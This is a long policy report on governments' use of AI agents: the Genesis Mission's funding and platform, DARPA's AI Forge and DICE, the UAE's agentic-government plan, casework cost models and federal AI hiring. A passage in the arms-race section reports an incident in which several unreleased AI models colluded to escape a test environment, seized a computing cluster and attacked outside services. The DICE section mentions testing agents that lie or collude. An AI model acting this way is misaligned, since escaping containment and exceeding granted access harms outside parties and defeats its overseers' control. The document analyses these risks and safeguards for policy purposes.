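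Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but did not say which (Alspach, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, 2026). Their independent discoveries support the Los Alamos argument that a rival might make similar ones.

These disclosures were voluntary, and a company has little reason to study how to find a submarine. A government pool would still need the companies' models, and the best ones may be unreleased, as they were in both the November research and the Navier–Stokes project. The government should ask for early access to these models and for machines to run them on. Its own pool is most useful for classified problems. For public mathematics and cryptography, it could pay companies and universities to search for results and check them.

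### Arms races, secrecy and misuse

Generous and colleagues recommend readying a broad range of weapons so that no single discovery could stop the United States from responding to an attack. They admit that this could start "a destabilizing arms race". They worry, too, that a country that falls a few months behind in AI might attack its rival's data centres. They propose agreed rules on such attacks, confidence-building measures and possibly treaties.

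They do not discuss whether the factory itself could provoke a race. It might, because a rival cannot tell whether the agents are looking for weaknesses to repair them or to exploit them. The government could reduce this suspicion by publishing weaknesses in codes that everyone uses, but it could hardly publish new ways to find submarines.

They point out that other countries would hide any breakthrough that gave them an advantage, so the absence of public reports is not reassuring. They do not consider the problems secrecy would cause for an American pool. Anthropic showed the HAWK attack to the designers in June and published it in July, and outsiders could then test it. A classified pool could ask only reviewers with security clearances, which would make checking slower and mistakes more likely to survive. An agency that found a flaw in a widely used code might also keep it secret for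 spying and leave its own country's banks exposed, so someone outside the agency should decide such cases.

The authors have "not found a satisfactory way" to respond to misuse by small groups if AI lets many more people make dangerous weapons. They doubt that safeguards on models, medical countermeasures or stricter controls on weapons materials will be enough. A pool would add to this danger if someone stole its results, because a list of designs that have passed tests is far more useful to a terrorist than a model that might produce such a design.

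The agents could also get out of control. IFP, a US think tank, describes an incident in July 2026 in which several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Generous and colleagues want an air-gapped machine for studying AI that has escaped human control, along with teams ready to respond if an AI escapes. The pool should also run on air-gapped machines, although a member of staff could still steal the results.

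*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a much larger government project, one to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Staff could report concerns through a protected channel, and those concerns would have to be resolved. Technical staff as well as leaders could order an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts would have legal power to block important decisions. A research pool could adopt all three safeguards. The board would matter most in a secret programme, where voters and outside scientists could not tell whether the agency was using the pool for something Congress never approved.

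## Public research programmes that use AI agents

The new supercomputers at Los Alamos are part of the Genesis Mission, a much broader national programme to use AI in science. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, leads it. Hundreds of research teams work on their own problems but share computers, models and data, whereas Generous and colleagues had proposed a single large pool of agents.

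According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), the mission aims to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ...". That requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, but it is not clear what should be measured. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Congress that the measures of success included computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists use them. All of these could improve without leading to more discoveries. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives the aim as doubling "R&D output", which is an easier target than productivity because a country can raise output by spending more.

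### Money announced and money awarded

*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains that the order provided no money because an executive order can assign work to agencies but cannot provide new funding or legal authority. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced its first $320 million of awards for the mission, largely to its own laboratories. Some of that money came from programmes the department had opened in 2024, before the mission existed.

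On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The projects came from a funding call worth $293 million, as MeriTalk reported. Skinner (2026) described the 278 awards as "sharing up to $5 billion", confusing the call with the "more than $5 billion" that the White House announced at about the same time. The call offered $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months for a first-phase project, far less than the average of about $18 million each that $5 billion would have provided. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) warns that it could still cancel a selection during negotiations.

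More than 15 agencies pledged the $5 billion, which includes access to datasets and research facilities as well as grants. The Pentagon alone planned to commit over $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027, which had not yet begun. Not all of the $5 billion is extra money for science. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that it would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil has rejected reports that his own office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

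In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million. Its three rounds total at most about $770 million. The department will have spent much less than that so far, since the larger projects run for about three years.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Department of Energy, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis, but in late November the department was still running on a stopgap budget that expires on 11 December. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time, access to models and tokens. This is hard to compare with cash because the price of tokens falls quickly.

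### How the platform is meant to work

The projects are supposed to share the American Science and Security Platform, which links the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and data with AI models. Under the executive order, the platform is meant to work as a closed loop, in which each experiment's result improves the choice of the next one.

One of the October awards went to a project on extracting rare-earth elements, the metals used in strong magnets. The team, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, wants molecules that could help separate these metals using electricity. If the project used the whole loop, an agent would first propose a few thousand molecules, and a supercomputer would calculate how well each one should bind to the metal. Robots in an automated laboratory would then make the best 20 and measure how much metal each captured. The measurements, including the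 failures, would be used to improve the model, and the agent would use it to propose the next batch.

The parts of this loop are at very different stages.

| Step | What does the work | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Agents and models, many of them from companies | Available to the selected teams |
| Simulate | The national laboratories' supercomputers | Running, with more machines on the way |
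| Test | Automated laboratories | Running in a few fields; a national network is still a plan |
| Return the data | The American Science Cloud, a shared store of data, models and software | Open, but much of the data is not ready for AI |

The American Science Cloud opened in the summer of 2026. The first funding round gave 342 organisations access to it, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, required the department to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem within 270 days, by 21 August. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that the department had already built workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments by themselves and adjust them to the results. But an overview on the Department of Energy's website still describes the integrated platform as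 something the mission "will build".

Data is the weakest part. Gil called it "the heart of the equation" in 2025 and said the mission would have to prepare datasets field by field. Almost a year later he told Wilkinson that this still required "a huge amount of effort". An old set of measurements may be useless to a model if nobody recorded the temperature or which instrument took them, because more computing cannot recover those details.

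The platform also depends on companies for many of its models, so it faces some of the same supplier risks as the Pentagon. In August the Department of Energy asked researchers and companies for advice on building its own open-weight models, as Bennet reported in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). IFP advises the department to be selective, because industry already leads in scientific models. A public model is worth paying for if it is trained on data that only the laboratories hold, or if outside scientists need to inspect it.

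### Why the laboratories matter so much

Gil has said that AI models can already do some things 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. A project that uses them will speed up far less. If a task takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and AI makes that task *k* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose simulations take up 20 per cent of a research project's time and AI makes them 1,000 times faster. The project then finishes only 1.25 times faster, because the other 80 per cent takes as long as before. To double the project's speed, AI would have to halve the total time, which is impossible in many fields unless the experiments get faster too.

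The Department of Energy's laboratories at Berkeley, Argonne and Oak Ridge pioneered automated experiments in materials science. In December 2025 the department commissioned an automated system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for studying microbes that live without oxygen. The robots can work overnight and at weekends, but experiments still have to wait for the microbes to grow.

The NSF plans to make this kind of equipment more widely available. Skinner reports that it announced $400 million over four years for 20 "AI-programmable cloud laboratories". GovConWire gives the figure as $380 million and names the Astera Institute as a partner. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out instructions that scientists send over the internet. A chemist at a small college could use equipment that the college could never buy, and another laboratory could repeat the experiment by running the same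 instructions. At the higher figure, each laboratory would get about $5 million a year, which has to cover staff and materials as well as robots.

Private companies are also building automated laboratories. IFP names three that have raised significant sums: Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI. It argues that the government should let industry lead where industry is ahead. Public laboratories would then do the most good in fields with little commercial promise, or where scientists want to publish all their results, including failures.

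### What the mission has achieved so far

In its first year, the Genesis Mission set many more targets than it reported measured results. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a nuclear energy project led by Idaho National Laboratory. It aims to halve reactor development time and operating costs, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Another target is to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster. Researchers at Savannah River National Laboratory are using AI to study the gases that escape when nuclear waste is turned into glass. The laboratory's director said that understanding these gases could reduce downtime and costs, but gave no figures for savings so far.

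The best-known measured result from the national laboratories is still the savings on the Aires Tide test vehicle, which may be due as much to 3D printing as to AI.

The small awards should eventually provide better evidence. According to Department of Energy slides presented in March 2026, each first-phase team must measure whether AI gives it an advantage. After six months, or nine with an extension, the department decides whether the team can compete for a larger award of $6 million to $15 million. This is a sensible way to find out where agents help, provided the department is willing to turn down most teams.

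The timetable could undermine the programme. The slides give 17 December 2026 as the deadline for first-phase teams to apply for larger awards, less than five months after the department selected them. Unless the department moves the deadline, which it said it might, teams will have to apply before finishing the test meant to show whether they deserve the money. The department should also publish the failures. If 200 teams report no advantage from AI, other governments could save a great deal by knowing which fields those teams worked in.

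### AI Forge and DICE

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, runs two other American programmes. AI Forge is the closer of the two to Genesis because it gives university researchers access to compute and models on the scale that frontier developers use, but its research is on AI itself. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for applicants, lists three research areas: understanding how models reach their decisions, keeping them under control, and making them resist attack.

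DARPA runs the programme with the NSF and CAISI, the government's AI standards body. DARPA reasons that companies underfund problems that matter to the military but have no quick commercial payoff. Eight frontier AI companies took part in a workshop in January 2026 to agree on the problems. One of these problems, which bears directly on research pools, is how to check the work of an AI system that knows more about a subject than human experts do. The Genesis teams will need any good answers that universities find.

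Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) studies how agents could plan and carry out military operations together when an enemy is jamming their communications and no central computer can direct them. Like the Los Alamos proposal, it involves 100,000 agents, but it is not a research pool.

The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents* describes how the agents will share work. An agent that receives a mission does the part it can and offers the rest to its neighbours, which may bid for it based on cost or ability. If an agent fails, its task goes back on offer. Software attached to each agent helps it cooperate and corrects it when it strays from its role. The 36-month programme starts with about 500 simulated agents, then moves to 5,000, some of which will lie or turn against the others, and reaches 100,000 only in the last year. DARPA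 will compare these groups with agents that have a central coordinator, and it has ruled out developing or launching real autonomous systems under the programme.

A pool of research agents usually has no reason to give up its coordinator. OpenAI's agents proved their result about fluids after the company moved them to the most promising problem, and that move would have been harder without a coordinator. Still, DARPA's tests are meant to provoke collusion between agents, which anyone running a large pool would want to be able to detect.

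### Programmes in other countries

Britain has a similar but much smaller programme. In January 2026 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency chose 12 of the 245 teams that applied to build "AI scientists" that can devise an experiment, run it and analyse the results. Each team gets about £500,000 for nine months, close to the terms of a first-phase Genesis award. The agency expects its teams to produce new findings by the end, whereas first-phase Genesis teams need only assess whether their method is promising.

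The European Union began a pilot called RAISE in November 2025, with €107 million from its research budget, to pool compute, data and talent for AI in science. Like Genesis, it faces the problem of combining data from many institutions, but across 27 countries. China's government put science first among the fields in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which calls for faster discovery through large scientific models and more automated research facilities. IFP notes that China has also recently overtaken the United States in conventional supercomputing, which the simulation step uses.

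Japan has joined the American programme. In June 2026 the two countries agreed a $1 billion partnership to share information, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). For a country with good instruments but no frontier developer, joining may be cheaper than building its own research platform. However, American officials will largely decide what the platform is for.

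### Who chooses the problems

The department began with 26 challenges, including fusion energy, water supply and digitising old nuclear records, and had 33 by August. Before the July awards, IFP argued that 26 was far too many. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project, to which officials often compare Genesis, "had one goal, not 26". The challenges came largely from work the laboratories were already doing, and they only partly matched the 21 priority areas in the funding call. IFP wanted the department to choose a few goals with measurable outcomes, and to decide whether its priority was achieving them or building a platform for all scientists.

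IFP acknowledges a political reason for the long list, which is that members of Congress may withhold support if the laboratories they represent get nothing. The list also has a scientific rationale, because nobody yet knows which fields agents will help most and it makes sense to try many of them cheaply. That justifies hundreds of awards at $750,000 each, but not at $15 million each. IFP's criticism will therefore matter most when the department chooses the next round.

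Emmanuel Jeannot, of the French research institute Inria, objects in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that national security and industrial competition set the mission's priorities, and that these differ from the priorities of scientists. This is partly true. Four of the 18 challenges that the White House described in July concern weapons, nuclear materials or biological threats, and NSPM-11 also directs agencies to use Genesis for security missions. But four others are about health, and the list also includes space data and the behaviour of living cells. Governments have long paid for research partly to stay ahead of rivals, and scientists have often learned a good deal from it.

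Proposed rules that would affect nearly all federal science are more worrying. Kovac reports that they would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, decide which research proposals get federal grants. Kratsios defended the change as a way to get more groundbreaking ideas, and said that NSF awards would still depend on merit. If the rules take effect, an official could steer both scientists and agents towards research the administration favours, and a platform shared by many projects would make this easier.

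Jeannot also warns that errors can build up in a closed loop. Suppose a sensor in the rare-earth laboratory reads too high whenever a molecule turns the liquid blue. The model learns that these molecules work well, the agent proposes more of them, and each round seems to confirm the mistake. A human chemist might notice this pattern, but an automated system may need a deliberate check, such as sending one sample in twenty to a laboratory with different instruments.

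Jeannot argues that if agents can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will be tempted to train fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to tell when the agents are wrong. Gil told Congress that the country needs more students who understand both computing and a physical science, and suggested that they spend time in the national laboratories. But at the same hearing Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of the committee, complained that the administration had proposed cutting the department's science budget by 7 per cent and had "fired world-class scientists".

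## How economic ministries use agents and plan for them

Economic ministries, such as those for finance, labour and trade, need agents that get routine work right most of the time, and staff who catch the mistakes. A benefits office can't throw away most of what its agents produce, as a research programme can, because someone is waiting for a decision on every case.

These ministries also plan how the rest of the economy will get compute, electricity, access to models and trained workers. Success at this planning does not bring success at using agents in their own work, or the reverse. For example, a government could build many data centres while its tax office still copies figures between forms by hand.

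### What American agencies report

Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses in US federal agencies' 2025 inventories. These include AI of any kind, and most are probably not agents. A translation program and an agent that processes claims would each count as one use. Some agencies listed R and Stata, which are ordinary statistics tools, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices.

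The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported 17 uses, about half of its total, that support benefits processing and other services. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 166 in health care alone. These counts don't measure how much work the tools do, since one of the 17 might help with every claim or with a few dozen.

Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all uses. The 11 small agencies that took part, each with fewer than 1,000 staff, reported 60 uses in total. An agency of that size can hardly spare engineers to test an agent, so Brookings favours shared contracts and tools.

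Agencies also disagree about which uses need the strictest safeguards. They labelled 445 uses "high-impact" in 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement left the label off when the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection applied it to similar uses. Under the narrower view, a benefits office could have an agent draft every decision and still avoid the label because an official signs each one, even if the official approves nearly every draft and the agent is in effect making the decisions.

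Brookings cites failures of automated government in the Netherlands and Australia as warnings. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they rightly claimed benefits. Robodebt's software was much simpler than an agent, but an agent that misreads a rule can do the same kind of damage. It may repeat the mistake in every similar case, whereas a hundred officials are unlikely to all misread the rule in the same way.

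### The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone much further than the United States in setting a target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they make the change. The cabinet also approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it securely between government bodies. Agents will need this shared data to complete a case without asking a person for the same document twice.

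In May the UAE government launched a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, the Dubai Media Office announced. It also launched its first four agents, which, according to Dubai Protocol, work on procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The tax agent is supposed to verify data and speed up audits. The country has 743,000 corporate tax registrants, according to *Sheikh Maktoum directs FTA to prepare for UAE plan* in Emirates 24|7. If the agent checked them all and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, more than 7,000 would face needless questions.

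Next, each of 50 federal bodies had to complete "a full agentic AI service launch" in a 90-day sprint. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes three phases: choosing a service, redesigning it, and planning how to build it. The last phase produces technical requirements and an initial plan, so a ministry could apparently finish the sprint before an agent had handled any cases.

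On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy. Its targets include halving the time that government operations take and running at least 90 per cent of the agents on secure government infrastructure, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, which draws on the state news agency. The cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* reported that the government named 17 Emirati and foreign partners for FedAI two days later. Mira, an agent that will let people ask for any connected service in their own words, is due in March 2027.

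The November strategy describes the main target more loosely than the April announcement did. Half of government operations are now to use models "supported by" agents, which could include services where an agent drafts and an official decides. Such services are easier to achieve and probably safer.

It is still unclear what "half of government" means. Suppose ten of a ministry's 100 services account for 95 per cent of its cases. The ministry could move the 50 least-used services to agents and meet the target while leaving nearly all its work unchanged. A target to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government work by 90 per cent is even harder to interpret. An office that already gets 95 per cent of its decisions right can't raise that figure by 90 per cent. It could cut its errors by 90 per cent, from 50 in every 1,000 decisions to five, but to show this it would first have to publish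 its current error rate.

The government's announcements describe launches, training and platforms, but give no error rates, processing times or savings. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, reports that the project's first phase consisted mainly of building skills, surveying services and setting priorities. In October Dubai, one of the seven emirates, started its own programme to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the federal plan as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly cause harm but nobody has reported any.

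The four agents launched in May could provide the first real evidence. The government could publish how many of the audits that the tax agent helped with found unpaid tax, and how many of those findings taxpayers overturned on appeal. Ministers whose careers depend on speed have little reason to volunteer such figures, so an independent auditor should collect them.

### What a case costs

A rough budget shows what a ministry needs to know before it gives casework to an agent. Suppose the agent costs $5 per case, and an official's review of its draft costs $20. If the draft is wrong, an official does the case again from the beginning for $100, which is also what the case would have cost without an agent. If *p* is the share of cases the agent gets right, the average cost is

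$5 + $20 + (1 − *p*) × $100

| Agent's success rate | Average cost per case | Staff time saved, at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | $100 | – |
| 21 per cent | $104 | 1 per cent |
| 41 per cent | $84 | 21 per cent |
| 80 per cent | $45 | 60 per cent |

The agent breaks even at a success rate of 25 per cent. If the UAE's target of halving the time for government operations refers to staff time, a ministry with these costs would need a success rate of 70 per cent to meet it.

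The two lower rates are close to recent scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Freelance work such as designing a product or animating a video is very different from deciding a benefits claim, so a ministry can't use these scores to predict how well an agent will handle its own cases.

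An agent with a low overall success rate may still be worth using for some cases. Suppose a fifth of the cases are simple, and the agent gets 85 per cent of those right but only 5 per cent of the others. Its overall success rate is 21 per cent, and giving it every case costs $104 per case. If the ministry gives it only the simple cases, those cost $40 each and the average across all cases falls to $88. This works only if the ministry can recognise simple cases cheaply, for example because the claimant has one employer and no missing documents.

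The table also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft. Suppose they catch nine in ten, and each wrong decision that gets through costs $2,000 in appeals and corrections. The average cost per case is then $83 at 80 per cent success and $196 at 41 per cent. If officials working alone got 2 per cent of cases wrong, their average would be $140, so using the better agent would save $57 per case, while using the weaker one would add $56.

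The $5 figure also needs checking, since a demonstration may leave out the cost of failed attempts or of the staff who set it up. In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a striking claim about the cost of agents to argue for independent evaluation. A ministry could run its own evaluation by testing the agent on a few hundred closed cases and recording every cost.

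An agency should run a pilot before it promises any savings. The US Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for new government systems, generally expects agencies to repay the money out of later savings or budgets. In the simple version of the budget, an agent that handles a million cases a year saves $16 million if it succeeds on 41 per cent of them and loses $4 million if it succeeds on 21 per cent. Without a pilot, the agency may not know which result to expect.

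Cost per case also leaves out what people think of the service. Brookings cites a survey of more than 13,000 US airline travellers, whose opinion of airport security had improved because staff communicated better with them. Facial recognition had helped to shorten the queues, but it wasn't the reason for the improvement. If agents free officials from copying data, a benefits office could have them spend some of the freed time talking to claimants, although it would then save less money.

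The US Paperwork Reduction Act slows agencies down when they want to find out what claimants think. An agency may need six to nine months to get approval for a survey of the public, and by then it may be using a different model.

### Falling prices and growing bills

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, roughly the same as the 47 per cent quarterly fall that makes it so hard for US agencies to budget. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost per question on one test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

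The rate at which AI prices fall varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices at a fixed performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. For a ministry's own casework, the rate could easily be closer to the slow end.

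Even a 13-fold fall in model prices over a year changes the casework budget little. The $5 fee falls to about 38 cents, but at an 80 per cent success rate the average cost only falls from $45 to about $40, because nearly all the rest pays for officials' time. At a 21 per cent success rate, using the agent goes from costing slightly more than using an official to costing almost exactly the same, at just over $99.

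A better model makes a much bigger difference. A ministry with a million cases a year might have to choose between last year's model, which succeeds in 41 per cent of cases at the new low price, and a new one that succeeds in 80 per cent at $5 per case. The old model would cost $0.4 million and the new one $5 million, but the total cost, including staff, would be about $79 million with the old model and $45 million with the new one. The ministry should pay 13 times as much for the new model, even though an auditor who looks only at the software budget will think it has wasted the money.

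Many customers will make the same calculation, which helps explain why spending on AI keeps rising even as older abilities become cheap. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Some of that money pays for training new models, but Epoch AI also reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

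A planning ministry has to prepare for two markets, because AI as capable as last year's best models will soon be available to almost everyone, while the newest models will stay scarce and expensive. According to Epoch AI's review of 2025, the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier on several benchmarks, so an accountant's office could run one on its own computer. A country without a frontier developer may not be able to get the newest models at any price.

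The fall in prices affects what a government should buy in advance. Some of it comes from models that need less computing for the same work, which makes the chips a country already owns more useful. Most of the rest comes from newer and better chips, which make the old ones less valuable. Land, buildings and grid connections lose value much more slowly and often take years to arrange, so it makes sense to commit to those early and buy the chips in stages. For the same reason, a ministry that buys tokens should avoid a five-year contract unless the price falls with the market and the ministry can switch to newer models.

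### How national plans measure success

China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, sets the best-known targets for the spread of agents. It calls for new intelligent devices, agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It doesn't define the rate or give a separate figure for agents.

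Before agents became useful, the European Union's Digital Decade programme set a target for at least 75 per cent of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 concentrates on supply. It calls for at least 20 times as much public compute for AI research by 2030 and includes "AI Growth Zones", where data centres are supposed to get planning permission and power more quickly.

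| Plan | What it counts | How it could succeed on paper |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus | Spread of intelligent devices, agents and similar applications | People buy new phones with AI features they rarely use |
| EU's Digital Decade | Companies that use cloud computing, big data or AI | Companies move their email to the cloud |
| Britain's action plan | Public compute for AI research | The new machines wait for usable data |
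| UAE's federal strategy | Government operations supported by agents | Ministries automate services that few people use |

All four count things that a government can influence directly and report within a few years. The economic benefit takes longer to appear and is harder to attribute. Dubai has the same problem with its plan to move private companies towards using agents within two years. The programme includes training for the emirate's business councils, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai’s private sector*. Attendance would be easy to count, but a shipping company could send 20 people on a course without changing how it works.

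A better survey could ask a sample of companies how many hours of work people would have to take over if the companies' agents stopped for a week. A company that bought a subscription but didn't use it would answer zero. The shipping company might answer 300 hours if agents actually prepared its customs forms. The survey would miss some benefits, such as new products, and managers would have to guess at the hours. But the answers would be much closer to what the ministry wants to know than the number of licences sold.

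### Does capability or organisation set the pace?

How urgently a ministry needs all this depends on what is holding agents back. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that how fast AI has its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where an answer is easy to verify and on more open-ended ones. Benefits work includes both kinds of task, such as checking that a payment adds up and judging whether a claimant is too ill to work.

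Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts much more weight on capability and the compute that drives it. It also expects physical research to advance less than digital work, because laboratories and approvals take time, but argues that strong AI will create large incentives to overcome such bottlenecks. The casework budget shows how this could happen in a ministry. On a million cases a year, an agent with a 41 per cent success rate saves $16 million, while one with an 80 per cent rate saves $55 million, enough to pay for a lot of work on old databases.

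This incentive is weaker in government, for the reasons Vaintrob gave, and a ministry that saves money may get a smaller budget the next year. Rules also slow the switch to a better model. In the United States, a major change to a system typically triggers a new security assessment. If the ministry in the example has to wait for approval to move from a 41 to an 80 per cent success rate, each month of delay costs it about $3.25 million.

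The American inventories give some support to Kapoor and colleagues. Models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, yet most uses with a known stage had not moved beyond a pilot. This evidence is fairly weak, because many of the uses were new and would have been at an early stage however good the agency was. The quick launch of GenAI.mil suggests that a large organisation can move fast when its leaders insist, at least for drafting tools.

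The UAE could provide a much better test, since dozens of its ministries and agencies will share one platform. If they all improve at about the same time when a new model arrives, the old model's capability was holding them back. If some settle similar cases twice as fast as others with the same model, the difference probably comes from their data, rules and staff.

In the casework budget, which side is right depends on the agent's success rate. Below 25 per cent, the agent can't pay for itself on the full range of cases, however the ministry reorganises. Above that, how much of the possible saving the ministry gets depends increasingly on its own preparation. On at least one test of paid work, the best agents went from below 25 per cent to above it within months. Connecting a ministry's records can take years, so a ministry that waits for a good enough agent before it begins that work will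 probably start too late.

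## Hiring and borrowing people with AI skills

Connecting records, testing agents and checking their work take skilled people, and five kinds are especially scarce. The benefits ministry that wants agents to prepare decisions on appeals needs engineers who can connect an agent to the payment system without giving it access to all the ministry's files. It needs evaluators to build tests from old cases and interpret the results, and security specialists to look for ways an outsider could hijack the agent. It needs officials who understand AI well enough to buy it, for example by refusing a five-year contract at today's token price. It also needs managers who can redesign the work, because if an agent drafts 20,000 decisions for the same few reviewers, the appeals will be delayed at review instead.

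The managers may be the hardest to find, since they have to understand both benefits law and agents. An engineer or a lawyer can learn the other subject, but that takes time.

### What agents can take over

Agents already do part of each of these jobs. They can write code that links two databases, turn old appeals into test cases, and compare bids. They can also search logs for signs of trouble, as Claude did with Anthropic's test transcripts. So a small team can do much more than it could two years ago.

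Governments can also use AI to hire people. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies in August that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably don't need the stricter risk checks, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Such tools could speed up hiring, but they could also reject good people with unusual careers, such as the self-taught researchers who are fairly common in AI safety.

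US rules for contractors offer a sensible way to decide which tasks should stay with people rather than AI agents. A contractor may gather information and give advice, but only a government employee may perform "inherently governmental" functions, which include using discretion on the government's behalf. Similarly, an agent could list the records it needs for an appeal and explain why, but an official would decide whether to grant access. An official should also accept the remaining risk, sign the contract and have the power to switch the agent off. The government can then question or dismiss that official if the decision turns out badly.

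The official needs enough skill to disagree with the agent, and a security clearance if the records are secret. Someone who can't follow the code that connects two databases has to trust the agent's claim that the code is safe. A ministry that uses agents needs fewer specialists, but it matters more that they are good.

### Pay and permanent jobs

Governments can hire such people permanently, but they pay much less than AI companies do. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, put the highest ordinary federal salary at $195,200. Bonuses can raise the total to at most $250,600, about half of what the median software engineer at an AI company earns. OPM can approve "critical position pay" above that limit for particular jobs. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster, but the memorandum can't increase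 their salary budgets.

Shares are another obstacle, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares and federal employees are not allowed to work on matters that affect their own investments. An engineer from a frontier developer might have to sell most of those shares before advising on which model to buy. Few people would do that for a job that also pays half their current salary.

### The US Tech Force

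OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit 1,000 technologists, most of them early in their careers. Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent* describes two-year contracts at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. OPM tests the candidates, and agencies choose from its list and pay the salaries. About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, agreed to help with training and lend managers.

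Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, 35 for every place. But only ten recruits had started work by May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), although OPM's director, Scott Kupor, had hoped to fill all the places as early as the end of March. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the number rose to about 60 in June and 500 in mid-November.

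Most of the delay came after people had applied. Agencies were not used to hiring from a central list, and their personnel offices were unsure which of the usual rules applied. The Department of Energy's chief information officer said that getting chosen recruits started also took a long time. Another official wrote publicly that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave. OPM has also been short of staff, having shrunk by a third (Heckman, 2026, *OPM shrinks its workforce by a third, seeks further staffing cuts*).

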